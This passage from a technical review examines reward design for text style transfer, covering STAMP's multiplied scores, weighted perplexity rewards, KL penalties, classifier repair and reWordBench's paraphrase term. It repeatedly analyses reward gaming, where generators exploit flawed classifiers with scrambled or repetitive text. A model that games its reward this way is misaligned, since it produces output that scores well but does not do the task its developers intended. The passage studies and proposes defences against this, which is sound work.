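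Multiplying the scores makes it hard for high scores to compensate for a very low one. Suppose a scrambled rewrite scores 0.99 on style, 0.90 on meaning and 0.02 on grammar, while a well-formed one scores 0.80, 0.80 and 0.95. With all exponents at 1, the rewards are 0.018 and 0.61. Averaging the scores would give 0.64 and 0.85, a much smaller difference.

STAMP uses the reward to choose training pairs, not directly as a training signal. It generates ten rewrites of each source text and trains the generator to make the rewrite with the highest reward more probable relative to the one with the lowest. It then repeats the process with the updated generator.

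A pair can still favour the rewrite that is worse on one of the three scores. If one rewrite has scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, its reward is 0.51. Another with 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90 has a reward of 0.29, so training favours the first, although it is less grammatical. Raising γ, the exponent on the grammar score, to 3 would make the second rewrite the winner, with rewards of 0.18 and 0.23. In every round, STAMP counts how often the winner is worse on each score and adjusts the exponents. But its rule is designed to leave grammar with the most such cases, then meaning, then style, so grammar has the lowest priority.

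That may explain the fluency results. On a corpus of eleven styles, including Shakespeare and tweets, STAMP's outputs had an average grammar score of 0.801. STEER, an earlier reinforcement-learning system that multiplies the same three kinds of score without exponents, reached 0.905. On GYAFC, STAMP scored slightly higher than STEER, 0.941 to 0.930, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.968 without any examples.

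Seven language-processing researchers also judged 55 outputs per system from the eleven-style corpus. For style, they chose between the source style and the target style, so guessing would give 0.50:

| System | Style, classifier | Style, people | Fluency, people (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with five examples | 0.16 | 0.59 | 1.79 |
| STEER | 0.58 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| STAMP | 0.79 | 0.64 | 1.57 |

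STAMP's lower fluency rating is statistically significant, even though its training reward included the same grammar classifier that was used to evaluate it. STAMP scored 21 points higher than STEER on the style classifier, but human raters found no significant difference in style. STAMP may have learned to exploit the style classifier, or the raters may have found the styles hard to recognise, which is the paper's explanation.

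STAMP also produced repetitions and invented content, and *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization* concludes that STAMP's reward does not fully capture the intended goals. A grammar classifier can probably detect scrambled text but miss a well-formed sentence that repeats itself. It can also reject genuine Shakespearean sentences, as happened in Krishna and colleagues' work, so a strong grammar term could push a generator away from that style.

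### Weights for style and perplexity

Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, add the scores instead of multiplying them. Their generator is a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked text and fills in the words over many steps. At each step it predicts the missing words with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference between the two. A small network is trained to set the amount of exaggeration, called the guidance strength, at 30 points during generation, while the language model stays frozen.

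The reward for sentiment transfer is a weighted sum of a RoBERTa classifier's probability, a fluency score and a similarity score. The fluency score is

r = 1 − (PPL − 1)/299

where PPL is GPT-2's perplexity, and r is 0 for any perplexity above 300. The weights depend on the direction:

| Direction | Style | Fluency | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Positive to negative | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

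Zhou and Van de Cruys give fluency more weight when making text negative because they found that the fluency of negative outputs needed more improvement. Style accuracy in that direction was already close to 100%.

The weights can determine whether a broken text gets a higher reward than a fluent one. Suppose the broken text has a perplexity above 300, a style probability of 0.99 and a similarity of 0.7, while the fluent text has a perplexity of 100, a style probability of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.8. The broken text gets the higher reward with the negative-to-positive weights (0.66 against 0.58), but the fluent text does with the other weights (0.63 against 0.37). Because perplexity is capped at 300, further damage to a text already above the cap adds no penalty.

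The learned guidance lowered perplexity in both directions compared with the best constant setting:

| Direction | Guidance | Style accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | Constant | 32.8% | 137.2 |
| Negative to positive | Learned | 40.2% | 110.1 |
| Positive to negative | Constant | 99.0% | 184.7 |
| Positive to negative | Learned | 99.4% | 145.2 |

These results do not isolate the effect of the fluency term, because the constant setting used no reward at all. Zhou and Van de Cruys also varied the balance of the weights and found that more weight on style improved control but reduced fluency, which is better evidence that the term matters. However, they used perplexity both to guide training and to measure the result, and they reported no human ratings.

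Freezing the language model limits how far it can learn to game the training signal, because training can change only how strongly the instruction affects the text. It also limits how much training can repair faulty sentences. Zhou and Van de Cruys list repeated words and reduced fluency under strong guidance among the remaining problems, and in one output from the learned guidance, rising water "threatened threatened to engulf the entire vessel".

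### A reward that adds to the lexical signal

*Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* has a combined reward without a grammar or fluency score. It gives a weight of 0.5 to the style of the whole text, 0.3 to vocabulary and 0.2 to similarity with the source. The vocabulary term compares the rewrite's TF-IDF vector with a typical vector for each level of intensity, then converts the similarities into shares:

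R_lex = exp(sim_target/T) / Σⱼ exp(sim_j/T)

The temperature T is 0.01, which magnifies small differences. If all five sentiment levels have a similarity of 0.48, the target's share is 0.20. If the target's similarity rises to 0.50, its share increases to 0.65. A few typical words can therefore raise the reward considerably.

Like the TF-IDF comparison, the readability score for the whole text ignores word order. It comes from the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

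FRE = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Shuffling the words within each sentence changes none of these counts, so both style rewards would be the same for a scrambled text. Only the similarity score, which uses RoBERTa's word vectors, might fall a little.

The paper reports no measure of fluency. Its published examples are grammatical, but it is unclear how typical they are. On Yelp, adding the vocabulary reward to the other two raised the combined style score from 0.44 to 0.45, but half of that score is the vocabulary reward itself. The average deviation from the intended star rating did not improve (0.2185 before and 0.2186 after).

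### What a KL penalty can limit

The intensity system's main protection against broken text is a KL penalty, which developers can add to any reward. The penalty needs no grammatical labels. Its main drawback is that developers must run the reference language model during training.

The penalty measures how much more probable a text has become than it was under the reference model, so it does not distinguish a useful change of style from a new error. If the reference model gives a good formal rewrite and a broken one the same low probability, the penalty for making either one common is the same. A strong penalty can therefore prevent the generator from learning a style that is rare under the reference model.

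A bad habit can also be cheap if the reference already has it occasionally, which may be why a penalty did not stop the ellipses in Pang and colleagues' translations. Suppose the original generator had put one in 5% of its outputs. Raising this to 75% adds at least

0.75 ln(0.75/0.05) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.95) = 1.70

to the KL divergence. At their penalty strength of β = 0.1, that costs 0.17 in reward, so the habit pays whenever it raises the average reward by more than that.

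Pang and colleagues cite research by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) on over-optimising reward models, which they take to suggest that a larger β probably improves true quality up to a point. But they found β hard to tune. They also argue that newer training algorithms do not solve the problem if the reward gives bad text a high score.

The 2026 intensity system starts with β at 0.05 and adjusts it during training to bring the divergence towards a target of 6. If that figure applies to whole texts, a typical output can be about e⁶, or 400, times as likely as it was under the reference. That is enough to allow a change of style and many kinds of error. Reranking has a firmer limit, because choosing the best of n candidates cannot make a text more than n times as likely as before.

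### Scrambled sentences as training examples

A KL penalty limits how far the generator can exploit the classifier's errors, but does not correct them. SACG tried to correct them by giving the classifier a parse of each sentence. A simpler option is to keep the classifier's architecture and add broken sentences to its training data, which has none. Training on sentences with the same content in different styles would not add any, because it removes topic as a cue but still uses only well-formed sentences.

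A program can easily make scrambled examples, and Gupta and colleagues found that a classifier can learn to recognise damaged text. But if developers label all scrambled text "informal", the classifier penalises a generator for scrambling its words when it has to write formally and rewards it for doing so when it has to write informally. A third label, "broken", avoids this because the classifier can then give a broken sentence a low probability of being either formal or informal.

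Random shuffling may be too easy to detect, however. A classifier could learn to detect a capital letter in the middle of a sentence, or very unusual word pairs such as "of You", and still accept "the terrible here is awkward". Swapping fewer words gives harder examples but less reliable labels, since a swap sometimes produces another good sentence. Even with accurate labels, the generator could start making errors that the examples don't cover, such as repeating a well-formed clause. No published experiment appears to have trained a style-transfer generator against a classifier repaired this way.

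### Labels for the generator's own outputs

Developers can also collect the generator's outputs during training and use them as new examples. These contain the errors the generator actually makes.

Yang and colleagues tested an automatic version with their language model, training it to give real sentences a high probability and the generator's outputs a low one. The task was to decode Yelp sentences in which a program had replaced between 20% and 100% of the words with code tokens. The original sentences are known, so outputs can be scored by BLEU against them, without a style classifier or a fluency model. Adding the generator's outputs to the language model's training changed BLEU by less than one point at 20%, 40% and 80% replacement, but lowered it from 74.1 to 71.8 at 60% and from 49.3 to 44.2 at 100%. Training also became very unstable, and they dropped the extra examples from their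 later experiments.

One likely reason is that the method treats every output as bad. Once the generator has decoded a sentence correctly, the language model has to both raise that sentence's probability as a real example and lower it as a generated one. The loss term for generated sentences also falls without limit as the probability approaches 0.

Human labels avoid the contradiction because people can accept the good outputs. Pang and colleagues list repeated annotation among the possible remedies for reward gaming. In their Sudoku experiment, someone checking random training examples would have had to inspect about 2,000, on average, to find one wrong label. But most of the trained generator's outputs ended in 7, so a sample of ten would have been enough to notice the pattern.

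This approach requires repeated labelling because the generator can produce a different error after each repair. Between rounds, the generator can exploit any remaining gaps in the training signal, and further rounds will not remove errors that the annotators overlook.

### Sensitivity to word order

To make an encoder sensitive to word order, Pham and colleagues trained it to spot swapped words before training it on the task's labels. This helped on most tasks but not on SST-2.

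A classifier could become a better guide for a generator without classifying normal reviews more accurately, so accuracy on human sentences may be the wrong measure. The rise in sensitivity on SST-2, from 0.31 to 0.46, is more relevant. By the sensitivity formula, the share of correctly labelled sentences that keep their label after shuffling fell from about 84% to 77%.

The extra training makes word order affect the classifier's score, but it does not ensure that bad order lowers the score. Shuffling a sentence can change its label from negative to positive, and a generator that has to write positive reviews would gain from producing such scrambled sentences. Developers would still need a "broken" label or a separate grammar score to penalise them.

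### Equal scores for paraphrases

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, studied the opposite fault, in which a reward model's score changes when it should not. They altered the questions and answers in an existing benchmark in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces, and found that leading reward models often stopped preferring the better answer. Their remedy adds a term to the training loss:

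(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

RM(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, s is the human score, and ỹ is an automatic paraphrase of y. Setting α to 10 heavily penalises the model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently.

On ordinary conversations, altering the texts lowered a standard model's accuracy by 15.3 points. The new term reduced that loss to 7.9 points, but accuracy on the original texts also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. The term also helped with alterations that were not in the training data. Llama 3 70B compared answers selected by the two reward models and chose those from the new one in up to 59% of cases. This last result may be less reliable because Llama 3 70B also wrote the paraphrases.

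The method could help a style classifier ignore accidental wording, but it could also make the classifier ignore style itself, because two paraphrases can have the same meaning and very different formality. For example, one of the benchmark's paraphrases changes "live in the ocean" to "inhabit the sea". Both effects are inferences, since Wu and colleagues did not train style classifiers.

Suppose a formality dataset gives "Gotta see both sides of the story." a score of 0.1 and "You have to consider both sides of the story." a score of 0.9, and training treats each as a paraphrase of the other. With α at 10, the scores a and b that minimise the loss are those that minimise

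(a − 0.1)² + (b − 0.9)² + 20(a − b)²

The solution is about 0.49 and 0.51. The difference has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.02, so the classifier can no longer guide a generator from one style to the other. The same would happen to pairs that differ only in syntax, such as an active sentence and its passive.

The paraphrase term might also make a classifier more tolerant of damaged text. Some of the benchmark's alterations delete words or swap letters, and a robust reward model should keep its ranking when both answers have this damage. But a generator's reward has to distinguish a damaged sentence from an intact one. For style transfer, the term would be safer in the part of the reward that measures meaning, where a formal sentence and its informal version should score alike.
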